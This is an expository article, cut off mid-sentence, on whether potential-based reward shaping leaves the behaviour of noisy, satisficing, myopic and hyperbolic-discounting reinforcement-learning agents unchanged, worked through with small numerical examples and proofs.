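# Does potential-based reward shaping leave boundedly rational and partly trained agents unchanged?

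## What potential-based shaping guarantees, and for whom

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. The reward function defines the task. For example, a cleaning robot might earn 100 for reaching its dock and lose 1 for every step. The reward for docking comes late and rarely, and a robot that has never reached the dock has very little to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

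Careless shaping changes the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the same failure in an example with only a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting an agent can keep collecting that forever. If the step back also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

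The general form of this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that the slides present. Give every state a number, its potential, and let the extra reward for a step be the discounted change in that number. Shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. (The idea is older than its fame. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in March 2025, Porteus had a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.)

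Much of the theory of reward learning now treats a reward and its shaped versions as equivalent, and some measures of the distance between rewards put them at distance zero. Whether this is safe depends on the agent acting on the reward. The 1999 theorem is about optimal policies, which many agents do not find, including people and partly trained networks.

### The setting and a small example

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions,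 and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t.

The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) minus V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. The regret of a policy is the value of the best policy minus the value of that policy.

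A small problem, the two-route example, illustrates this numerically. An agent starts in state s0 and has two actions. Action A, the near route, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B, the far route, gives no reward and leads to state m, where the only action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the action values at s0 are 1 for A and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for B, so a policy that always takes the near route has a regret of 0.8.

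### Why the extra reward cancels

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with zero at states where an episode ends. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Now add up the extra terms along a trajectory of T steps, discounting each one as the return does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

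For every state in the middle of the trajectory, the agent receives +γ^tΦ(s_t) on arrival at step t and loses the same amount on departure. These terms cancel because the shaping term and the return use the same γ. Only the terms for leaving the first state and arriving at the last remain. If the episode ends, the last potential is zero by definition. If it never ends, γ^T tends to zero, and so does the last term as long as Φ is bounded. The total is therefore −Φ(s0), whatever the agent does and whatever happens by chance. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its end points and not on the path.

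The rest follows almost for free. Every return from a state s falls by Φ(s), so every average of such returns falls by Φ(s) too:

$$V'_\pi(s)=V_\pi(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad Q'_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

This holds for every policy π, including the best one. The amount subtracted, Φ(s), does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. An action's advantage is unchanged because it is the difference of two quantities that both fall by Φ(s). Regret is unchanged for the same reason, so a policy that falls short of the best by 0.1 under the original reward also falls short by 0.1 under the shaped one. This step leads from the theorem to the guarantee for near-optimal policies in both Klassen and the notes *Reward Shaping*. The performance of every policy, averaged over starting states, drops by the same constant, so the order of all policies is also unchanged. *Partial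 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the same deduction.

In the two-route example, write ψ for the potential of s0 and φ for the potential of m. Action A now pays 1 − ψ. Action B pays 0.9φ − ψ, and the step out of m pays 2 − φ, so the value of B is

$$0.9\varphi-\psi+0.9\,(2-\varphi)=1.8-\psi.$$

The potential of m has dropped out. The action values are 1 − ψ and 1.8 − ψ, and the gap is still 0.8. The individual rewards, on the other hand, can end up looking like almost anything:

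| Potentials | A pays | B pays | Step from m pays | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| ψ = 1.8, φ = 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| ψ = 0, φ = −5 | 1 | −4.5 | 7 | 1 | 1.8 |

The potentials in the second row are the optimal state values. They move the whole difference between the routes to the first step, so the better action has the better immediate reward. This is what a designer hopes for, and Klassen notes that approximating the optimal value is a good way to pick a potential. The theorem applies equally to the last row, where the potential is terrible and the far route starts with a heavy loss.

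Shaping preserves the ranking of actions within one state and of policies from one starting point, but it can change the ranking of states because their values fall by different amounts. Before shaping, m is worth 2 and s0 is worth 1.8. After shaping, they are worth 2 − φ and 1.8 − ψ, and a suitable potential can put them in either order.

### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

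The condition on terminal states looks like small print, but the theorem fails without it. Suppose the state in which both routes end has potential k instead of zero. Action A then collects an extra 0.9k for arriving there. The far route arrives one step later and collects 0.81k. The gap between the routes becomes

$$(1.8+0.81k-\psi)-(1+0.9k-\psi)=0.8-0.09k,$$

which turns negative once k exceeds about 8.9. At k = 10 the near route is ahead by 0.1, and the shaped reward has made the wrong action optimal.

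Shaping failed here because the agent received the terminal potential k on arrival, and the episode ended before later shaping terms could cancel it. If the process stayed in the terminal state forever and shaping continued, each further step would add −(1 − γ)k, and the discounted sum of these terms would be exactly −k. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) makes this point with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the goal with no reward look better whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every discount factor used in practice does. The two-route example shows that the same problem can arise with a single terminal potential shared by all routes, because when γ is below 1 that potential is worth more to an agent that reaches it sooner.

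Ng and colleagues did treat goal states separately. By Grześ's account, they left the shaping reward undefined for steps *out of* a goal, which is reasonable, since nobody acts there. But the step that matters is the one *into* the goal, and the goal's potential enters the reward for that step. Grześ had once proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the final step, and his 2017 paper explains why it fails. The two-route example shows the problem. Without shaping on final steps, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.8 + 0.9φ − ψ, so potentials of ψ = 1 and φ = 0 lower B to 0.8 and reverse the choice. The last shaping term must be −Φ(s), with nothing added for the state the agent arrives in.

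The rule also applies to episodes cut short by a time limit. Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it. In practice, the damage from ignoring a distant time limit can be slight. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) has a limit of 324 steps and bounds the leftover shaping term by γ^324 times the largest potential. That bound is just under 4 per cent of the largest potential at γ = 0.99 and far too small to matter at γ = 0.9. Without discounting, the leftover term doesn't shrink. For that case, Klassen adds the conditions that every policy must eventually reach the terminal state and that the potential there must be zero.

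### Whether any other addition is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only reward change guaranteed to leave optimal policies unchanged, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

In the two-route example, no potential can produce a bonus of 0.5 on action A alone. The step out of m gets no bonus, so φ must be 0. Action B gets none either, so ψ must also be 0, and with both potentials at zero A can't get a bonus. Adding the bonus is still harmless here, because it raises A's value to 1.5 and B is worth 1.8. But if the payoff at the end of the far route drops from 2 to 1.5, B is worth only 1.35. That is more than A's original value of 1 but less than 1.5, so the same bonus reverses the choice. An addition that is not potential-based can therefore be harmless in a problem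 whose numbers the designer knows. The converse concerns additions that must be harmless whatever the numbers are.

The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a much weaker assumption. They assume only that whenever two different next states are possible from some state, different actions could lead to them, so that at least one environment compatible with what the designer knows lets the agent control where it goes. A designer who knows that the task takes place on a grid, and is unsure only about the walls, still can safely add nothing to the reward except shaping with a bounded potential.

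Part of their argument shows that a reward addition F must be potential-based if it shifts all returns from a given state by the same amount. In that case, every infinite trajectory from a state s has the same discounted total of F, written c(s). Separating out the first step gives c(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γc(s′) for every possible step. Setting Φ = −c and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form.

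Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that only potential-based shaping is safe for all transition dynamics, but that wider families of safe additions exist once a designer assumes more about the signal or the problem. He therefore objects when people take the converse of the guarantee to mean that every useful shaping signal must come from a potential.

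### From the same ranking to the same behaviour

People who write that shaping "doesn't change anything" may mean that it preserves the optimal policies, the ranking of all policies, or the behavior of a particular agent. Only the first two claims are theorems.

To see how optimal policies and the ranking come apart, give the agent in s0 a further action, C, which pays 0.5 and ends the episode. Add a bonus of 0.7 to C and to nothing else. C is now worth 1.2. It has overtaken A but not B, so the optimal policy is what it was and the order below it has changed. Anyone who ends up with the second-best policy will notice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make a related recommendation: since the algorithms that people use in practice often come without a guarantee of finding the global optimum,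 it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies. Shaping meets that stricter standard, and the theorem appears in this stronger form in recent applied work such as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). (The difference between the two claims only opens up in a particular problem. An addition that spares the optimal policies in every environment of the kind that Jenner and colleagues describe has to be shaping, and so it spares the ranking too.)

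Two rewards that rank all policies alike can still lead an agent to behave differently. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, positive scaling, redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its average, or any combination of these. In the two-route example, doubling every reward doubles the gap from 0.8 to 1.6. Shaping keeps the gap at 0.8 but rearranges the rewards the agent receives along the way. Either change could affect an agent's behaviour, depending on what the agent responds to.

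*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the example of a navigation task with a goal and some lava. One of its potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has potential −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step towards it earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode and raises the potential to zero. The theorem still holds, because the discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to 1 whether it ends in the lava or at the goal, and only the task reward separates the two.

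An agent model is a rule that takes a reward function and returns the behaviour of an agent given that reward, with the environment, the discount rate in the shaping term and the agent's own settings held fixed. The behaviour is usually a policy, but for a learner that explores at random it is a distribution over policies. Skalse and colleagues use functions of this type to group rewards into classes, putting two rewards in the same class when the function returns the same output for both. An agent model f has shaping invariance if f(R) = f(R′) for every reward R and every R′ produced by shaping R with a permitted potential.

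The definition matters even for an agent that optimises perfectly, because "take an optimal action" doesn't determine what the agent does when several actions tie. Suppose the far route's reward is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so that A and B are both worth exactly 1, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the larger immediate reward. Under the original reward it takes A, which gives 1 immediately, while B gives 0. Adding a potential of φ = 2 at m and zero at s0 raises B's immediate reward to 1.8, so the agent takes B. Both actions are optimal under both rewards, as the theorem requires, but the agent's behaviour has changed. An agent that picks among all optimal actions with equal probability would behave the same under both rewards, since its behaviour depends only on which actions are optimal.

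Ties are a corner case, but a learner that hasn't converged raises the same issue on a larger scale. A version of the theorem also holds for potentials that change during training, and Bahrpeyma notes that it constrains the set of optimal policies but does not describe the path a learner takes in finite time. Shaping invariance therefore has to be checked against the agent's own rule. A proof of invariance must cover every potential, because a single potential that changes the agent's behaviour refutes it.

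## Agents that choose noisily from exact action values

An agent can know exactly what each of its actions is worth and still choose badly, because it chooses with some randomness. The usual model of such an agent is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q_\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q_\star(s,a'))}.$$

Here Q⋆ is the action value under an optimal policy. The positive number β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. With β near zero it chooses almost at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best action. This way of turning a list of numbers into probabilities is called the softmax. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this the most prominent behavioural model in standard inverse reinforcement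 learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour.

### Why the potential drops out

Shaping lowers every action value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Inside the softmax this multiplies every exponential by exp(−βΦ(s)), in the numerator and in the denominator, and the factor cancels. In the two-route example with β = 1, the probability of the far route B is

$$\frac{e^{1.8-\psi}}{e^{1-\psi}+e^{1.8-\psi}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}}\approx 0.690,$$

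whatever ψ and φ are. The agent takes the worse route 31 per cent of the time under the original reward and under every shaped version of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same fact from the side of someone fitting a reward to observed behaviour: all shaped versions fit equally well, so the fitting objective is flat in those directions.

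The maximum causal entropy policy needs slightly more work. It maximises expected return plus a bonus at every step for the randomness of its own choice, weighted by 1/β. The result is again a softmax, but over "soft" action values, which solve

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm, divided by β, is the value of the next state to an agent that will choose randomly there and collect the bonus for doing so. It isn't obvious that shaping survives this, because the next state's action values now pass through a nonlinear function. But if every Q(s′, a′) falls by Φ(s′), the logarithm divided by β also falls by exactly Φ(s′). Put the shaped reward and the guess Q − Φ into the right-hand side:

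$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q(s',a')\big)-\gamma\Phi(s')\Big]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The guess solves the equation, which has only one solution, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that the soft action values also fall by Φ(s). The softmax then removes the shift as before.

In the two-route example the two policies coincide because the agent has no choice to make at m. They differ if m has two actions that each pay 2. The Boltzmann-rational agent still takes B with probability 0.690. For the entropy-maximising agent, m is now worth 2 + ln 2, or about 2.69, because choosing between the two actions at random earns an entropy bonus of ln 2. This raises the value of B to about 2.42 and the probability of taking it to 0.806. With a potential φ at m, the soft value of m drops to 2.69 − φ, but the shaping reward on arrival offsets this, so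 the probability stays at 0.806.

Some agents are rewarded for staying near a reference policy π₀ instead of for acting randomly. Their penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and their best policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)). Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that shaping with any bounded potential also changes Q to Q − Φ for these agents and leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference policy takes the near route nine times out of ten, then at β = 1 the agent takes B with probability 0.198 for every potential.

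A shorter argument covers both the bonus and the penalty, which depend on the policy and not on the reward. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return from a given state by the same constant. It therefore lowers the return plus the bonus, or minus the penalty, by that constant, and the same policy still maximises it.

### What the exact probabilities give away

Skalse and colleagues prove a converse to the softmax results (Theorem 3.3). If two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy in a given environment, they differ only by potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, which shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy policy.

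Suppose that B led with equal chance to m or to a twin of m. A designer could then pay 1 for arriving at m and −1 for arriving at the twin. The average reward for B would still be 0, and an agent that works with expected values would behave as before. S′-redistribution also covers any change to the reward for a transition that can't happen. (Adamczyk and colleagues claim that any addition which preserves the optimal policy of a KL-penalised agent must be potential-based. For rewards that depend on the next state this is too strong, because it leaves S′-redistribution out.)

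The proof for the Boltzmann case recovers the gaps between action values from the softmax probabilities. The gap between two actions' values is the logarithm of their odds divided by β. For example, if the probabilities are 0.690 and 0.310 and β is 1, the gap is ln(0.690/0.310) = 0.8. The exact policy therefore determines every gap in every state. If two rewards agree on all the gaps, the difference between their optimal state values can be used as a potential, and shaping the first reward with it produces the same action values as the second. Because these action values are equal, the shaped reward and the second reward have the same expected value for every action. They can differ only in how that average is split over the action's outcomes.

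An optimal policy reveals much less about the rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward changes that preserve it. Each state's value can be any number, as long as the expected reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state equals that number for every optimal action and is lower, by any amount, for every other action. In the two-route example, an optimal agent would take the far route whether the near route's reward was 1.79 or minus a million.

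Reward changes that leave the optimal policy alone can still change how a noisy agent behaves. The bonus of 0.5 on the near route, which did not affect the optimal policy in the previous section, cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.3 and the probability of B from 0.690 to 0.574. Doubling all rewards instead raises that probability from 0.690 to 0.832. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that scaling up the reward makes an entropy-maximising agent's policy less random but does not change the policy that maximises reward alone. Noisy agents are therefore more sensitive to the reward than perfect ones, but potential-based shaping does not change their behaviour.

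### Other rules for choosing

Agents can also use rules other than softmax to choose an action from its value. The table applies several rules to the exact values in the two-route example. Without shaping, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.8. With ψ = 0.5, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1.3. The rules that check actions in order start with A.

| Rule | Probability of B, no shaping | Probability of B, ψ = 0.5 |
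|---|---|---|
| Greedy: take the best action | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy: as greedy, but act at random 10% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Draw twice at random, keep the better action | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Take the first action within 0.9 of the best | 0 | 0 |
| Take the first action worth at least 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose in proportion to value | 0.643 | 0.722 |

The first five rules are invariant for every potential, as long as ties are broken independently of the rewards, because they use only the order of the action values or the differences between them. The last two rules use the values themselves.

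The agent that takes the first action worth at least 0.9 is a satisficer. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people choose this way, settling for an option that is good enough. Without shaping, A passes the test and the agent never considers B. A potential of 0.5 at the start pushes A below the threshold but leaves B above it, so the agent switches completely to B and its regret drops from 0.8 to zero. At ψ = 1 neither action passes, and the rule doesn't yet cover that case. This agent has no noise but is among the least invariant in the table, while the epsilon-greedy agent is perfectly invariant even though it acts at random a tenth of the time.

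A satisficer can also set its threshold relative to the best option. An agent that accepts anything within 0.9 of the best takes A under every potential, because the threshold moves with the values. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive softmax choice from a satisficer with this kind of relative threshold. Their agent falls short of the best option by no more than ε on average and is otherwise as random as possible. A larger ε gives a smaller β. In the two-route example, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.25, which shaping does not change.

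Under the ratio rule in the last row of the table, the value of A approaches zero as ψ rises towards 1, and the agent takes B almost every time. As ψ becomes large and negative, both values become large and their ratio approaches 1, so the agent chooses each action about half the time. Above ψ = 1 the rule fails, because it would give A a negative probability.

Softmax is also a ratio rule, with exp(βQ) in place of Q as the weight of each action, so the ratio form alone does not make an agent sensitive to shaping. The psychologist Duncan Luce studied the general family, in which every option has a weight and its probability is its share of the total. Adding a constant to all the values leaves the shares unchanged only if it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. The only continuous weights that meet this condition for every constant are exponentials, including the constant weight,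 which ignores value. An agent in Luce's family with continuous weights is therefore invariant under shaping only if it is a softmax agent.

The absolute level of the action values can also matter because of the mechanism that produces the choice. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to make softmax choices without comparing all the options. The agent sets a target value U\* and draws an option at random. If the option's value U is above U\*, the agent accepts it; otherwise, it accepts with probability exp(β(U − U\*)). It repeats this until it accepts an option. The paper proves that the accepted options follow the softmax distribution as long as the target is at least as high as the best available value.

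In the two-route example with β = 1, a fixed target of 2, and A and B equally likely to be drawn, the agent without shaping chooses B with probability 0.690 and needs 1.7 draws on average. A potential of ψ = 3 lowers both values by 3. This leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but the agent rejects nearly every draw and needs about 34 on average. With ψ = −1 the values rise to 2 and 2.8, so the agent accepts whatever it draws first and the probability of B falls to 0.5. Both effects occur because the agent keeps its old target under the new reward, and an agent that always sets the target to the best available value would avoid them. If the fixed-target agent also had a deadline, even the slowdown at ψ = 3 could change what it does.

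### Is this how limited agents fail?

All of these calculations assume that the agent knows the exact action values and chooses noisily among them. A Boltzmann-rational agent solves the whole decision problem, to the end of the episode, and then chooses noisily. It computes its values as though it would act optimally from the next step on, although its later choices will also be noisy.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same invariance for softmax choice over the advantages of *any* fixed policy, so the action values don't have to be optimal. An agent can evaluate its actions using a poor future policy and still be unaffected by shaping, provided that policy is the same under both rewards. The values must still be exact, which is the part of the model people dispute.

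The case for softmax as a model of limited agents comes largely from information theory. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the cost of deliberation. Before thinking, an agent has some prior tendency p₀ to take each option, and thinking changes this into a final distribution p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is larger for less likely results. The cost must then be proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. An agent that trades expected value against this cost maximises

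$$\mathbb{E}_p[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where U(x) is the value of option x. The best p is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). This is the KL-penalised policy from earlier for a single decision, with β now measuring the resources available for thinking. With no resources the agent follows its habits, and with unlimited resources it optimises.

Ortega and Braun argue that a limited agent doesn't have to know about the constraint, which answers the objection that optimising under a constraint would be even harder for it than plain optimising. The agent searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer summarises the results as a distribution. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) similarly says that interrupted planning looks from the outside as if the agent were optimising the formula above.

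Ortega and Braun support this with a theorem that the best of α random draws has nearly the same distribution as a softmax with β = α. But the bound is informative only when α is large, and by then both agents almost always pick the best option. For small α the two can differ, because keeping the best draw uses only the order of the values, while a softmax also uses the differences between them. In the two-route example, two draws give B a probability of 0.75 and a softmax with β = 2 gives 0.832. If the far route paid 20 instead of 2, the softmax probability would rise to nearly 1 and the other would still be 0.75. Both agents are invariant under shaping, so it doesn't matter here which is the better model of random search.

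The sequential version of the theory is more robust than the basic Boltzmann model. Ortega and Braun let β differ between decisions, so an agent can think hard about some choices and rush others. They also add a second parameter for chance events, which makes the agent risk-averse when it is negative. Shaping doesn't affect the agent's choices in either case, because the reward plus the discounted value of the next state falls by exactly Φ(s) for each possible outcome, and the exponential averages fall by the same amount. But a risk-averse agent of this type would react to S′-redistribution, which changes the spread of outcomes while keeping their average.

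The theory leaves out the computation needed to evaluate a single option. Ortega, Braun and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent can evaluate any option in a constant number of steps and is limited in how many options it inspects. This assumption fits an urn of numbered balls, an example in the 2012 paper, but it fits much less well when evaluating a move means thinking through everything that might follow from it.

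In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) argue against the Boltzmann model using the example of a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When both stars are easy to find, the person goes for the orange one. In a second maze, the best path to the orange star is just as long but harder to discover, and the person settles for the blue one. The true values are the same in both mazes, so a Boltzmann-rational agent would behave the same in both, and no choice of β can explain the difference.

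Jacob and colleagues also ran a test with simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. A model that inferred each agent's search budget predicted 44 per cent of its next moves exactly, against 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. The comparison favours the first model, because the simulated agents followed the search rule built into it. More tellingly, the fitted β did not differ significantly between agents that searched 1 step ahead and those that searched 20, although it should have if β measured an agent's resources. On human data from chess games and a colour-naming game, Jacob and colleagues report more cautiously that their approach matches or outperforms Boltzmann models.

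Other critics attribute the errors to similar causes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) models people who plan a few steps ahead and carry out that partial plan before planning again, so they can run into problems they didn't look far enough ahead to see. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) objects that random deviations can't capture systematic ones, but acknowledges that the Boltzmann model is still widely used. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is useful and has several justifications, but argues that noise doesn't account for every way people act suboptimally.

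Another, older complaint, which Ortega and Braun discuss, is that in a plain softmax the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Adding an exact copy of the near route to the two-route example lowers the probability of the far route from 0.690 to 0.527, although the agent has gained no real alternative. A prior that divides one route's share between the two copies restores the 0.690, so this is a weakness of softmax with equal priors more than of the general theory. Shaping leaves all of these probabilities unchanged, so the complaint does not bear on it.

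The objection from search costs applies to shaping. If people make mistakes while estimating values, a proof that assumes exact values doesn't apply to them, even if a softmax describes their final choices well. In the two-route example, a softmax agent that considered only the immediate rewards, 1 for A and 0 for B, would take B with probability 0.269. The potentials ψ = 1.8 and φ = 2 change those rewards to −0.8 and 0, which would raise that probability to 0.690.

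## Agents that discount the future too steeply or inconsistently

An agent that looks only at immediate rewards discounts the future completely. Most short-sighted agents discount it less steeply. They add up all the rewards along a path but weight a reward t steps away by γ′^t, where γ′ is smaller than the discount factor γ in the shaping term. Shaping can change what such an agent does even if the agent evaluates its options without error and always takes the best one.

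To see why, add up the shaping terms with the agent's own discount rate. Arriving in a state at step t now adds γ′^(t−1)γΦ(s_t) and leaving it subtracts γ′^tΦ(s_t), so the two no longer cancel, and a remainder is left for every state between the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma'^{\,t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma'^{\,t-1}(\gamma-\gamma')\,\Phi(s_t).$$

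The first term is the same for every action, as before, but the second depends on the route. For a myopic agent, γ − γ′ is positive, so the agent in effect receives extra reward each time it visits a state with a high potential. For an agent whose discount factor is higher than the shaping term's, γ − γ′ is negative, and the same visits in effect reduce its reward.

In the two-route example, an agent with γ′ = 0.4 values the near route A at 1 and the far route B at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it takes A. With shaping built on γ = 0.9, A is worth 1 − ψ and B is worth

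$$0.9\varphi-\psi+0.4\,(2-\varphi)=0.8+0.5\varphi-\psi.$$

The agent switches to B once φ exceeds 0.4. If it chooses by softmax with β = 1, its probability of taking B rises from 0.450 without shaping to 0.690 at φ = 2. That is the patient agent's probability in the previous section, so a good potential can correct short-sightedness.

A badly chosen potential can stop a myopic agent from ever collecting its reward. Suppose the agent can also wait at m for a step without reward. Without shaping, the myopic agent leaves m at once and collects its 2. With shaping, leaving gives 2 − φ and each step of waiting gives 0.9φ − φ = −0.1φ, so waiting forever is worth −0.1φ/(1 − 0.4), or −φ/6. Waiting forever is therefore better than leaving when φ exceeds 2.4. At φ = 3 the agent takes the far route but never finishes it, because leaving subtracts 3 from its reward and it always prefers to put that off.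 An agent with γ = 0.9 leaves immediately whatever φ is.

Building the shaping term with the agent's own rate restores invariance, because the original proof only needs the two rates to agree. B is then worth 0.4φ − ψ + 0.4(2 − φ) = 0.8 − ψ, and the agent takes A under every potential. Of course, this also means that shaping can no longer help it. And the new term is no longer harmless for anyone else. At φ = 2 and ψ = 0 it pays 0.8 for taking B and nothing for leaving m. To the myopic agent, 0.8 now is as good as 2 one step later, but for an agent with γ = 0.9 the far route has dropped from 1.8 to 0.8, below the near one. (Some policy-gradient methods create this mismatch inside the learner, by discounting more steeply when they estimate advantages.)

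### When preferences change with time

The repair assumes that the agent has a single discount rate, but people may not have one. Skalse and Abate point to evidence from a large behavioural literature that hyperbolic discounting describes people and other animals better than a single rate does. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so they drop steeply from now to the next step and more gently after that.

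For a general discount function d(t), the potential of the state at step t is multiplied by γd(t − 1) − d(t) in the agent's discounted return. With hyperbolic weights, d(t) = 1/(1 + t), and γ = 0.9, this coefficient is 0.4 for the first state after the start, about 0.12 for the second, zero for the ninth and slightly negative after that. The agent therefore favors high-potential states that are near and slightly avoids those that are far away. No single γ makes all the coefficients zero, because γ would have to be 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third.

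Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent at home can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1 or stay at home for 0. Once it has the membership, it can exercise, which gives −16 and then 30 on the next step, or go home for 0. At the start, the agent values buying and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it prefers that plan to staying at home. Once it is at the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

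"Optimal" can therefore mean several things, and Skalse and Abate define three. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and wrongly assumes it will follow it, so it buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given those, so it never buys the membership. Under exponential discounting, all three are optimal in the ordinary sense.

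Now shape the gym rewards in the ordinary way with γ = 1, for which the full programme has a return of 13 and is clearly optimal. Let c be the potential of the state after exercising and b the potential of the gym. At the gym, going home is worth −b. Exercising is worth

$$-16+c-b+\tfrac12(30-c)=-1+\tfrac{c}{2}-b,$$

so the agent exercises once c exceeds 2. A potential on the gym itself works less well:

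| Agent | No shaping | c = 3, b = 0 | c = 0, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises | Buys, exercises | Buys, exercises |
| Naive | Buys, goes home | Buys, exercises | Buys, goes home |
| Sophisticated | Stays at home | Buys, exercises | Buys, goes home |

In the last column, the sophisticated agent buys a membership that it knows it won't use, though before shaping it was the one that avoided wasting its money. Buying gives an immediate reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and the later penalty of 3 for leaving the gym counts only half, so the agent values buying and then leaving at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

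### Shaping that hyperbolic agents ignore

There are changes of reward that leave these agents alone, but they don't have the familiar formula. Skalse and Abate start from the values. For the naive agent they define

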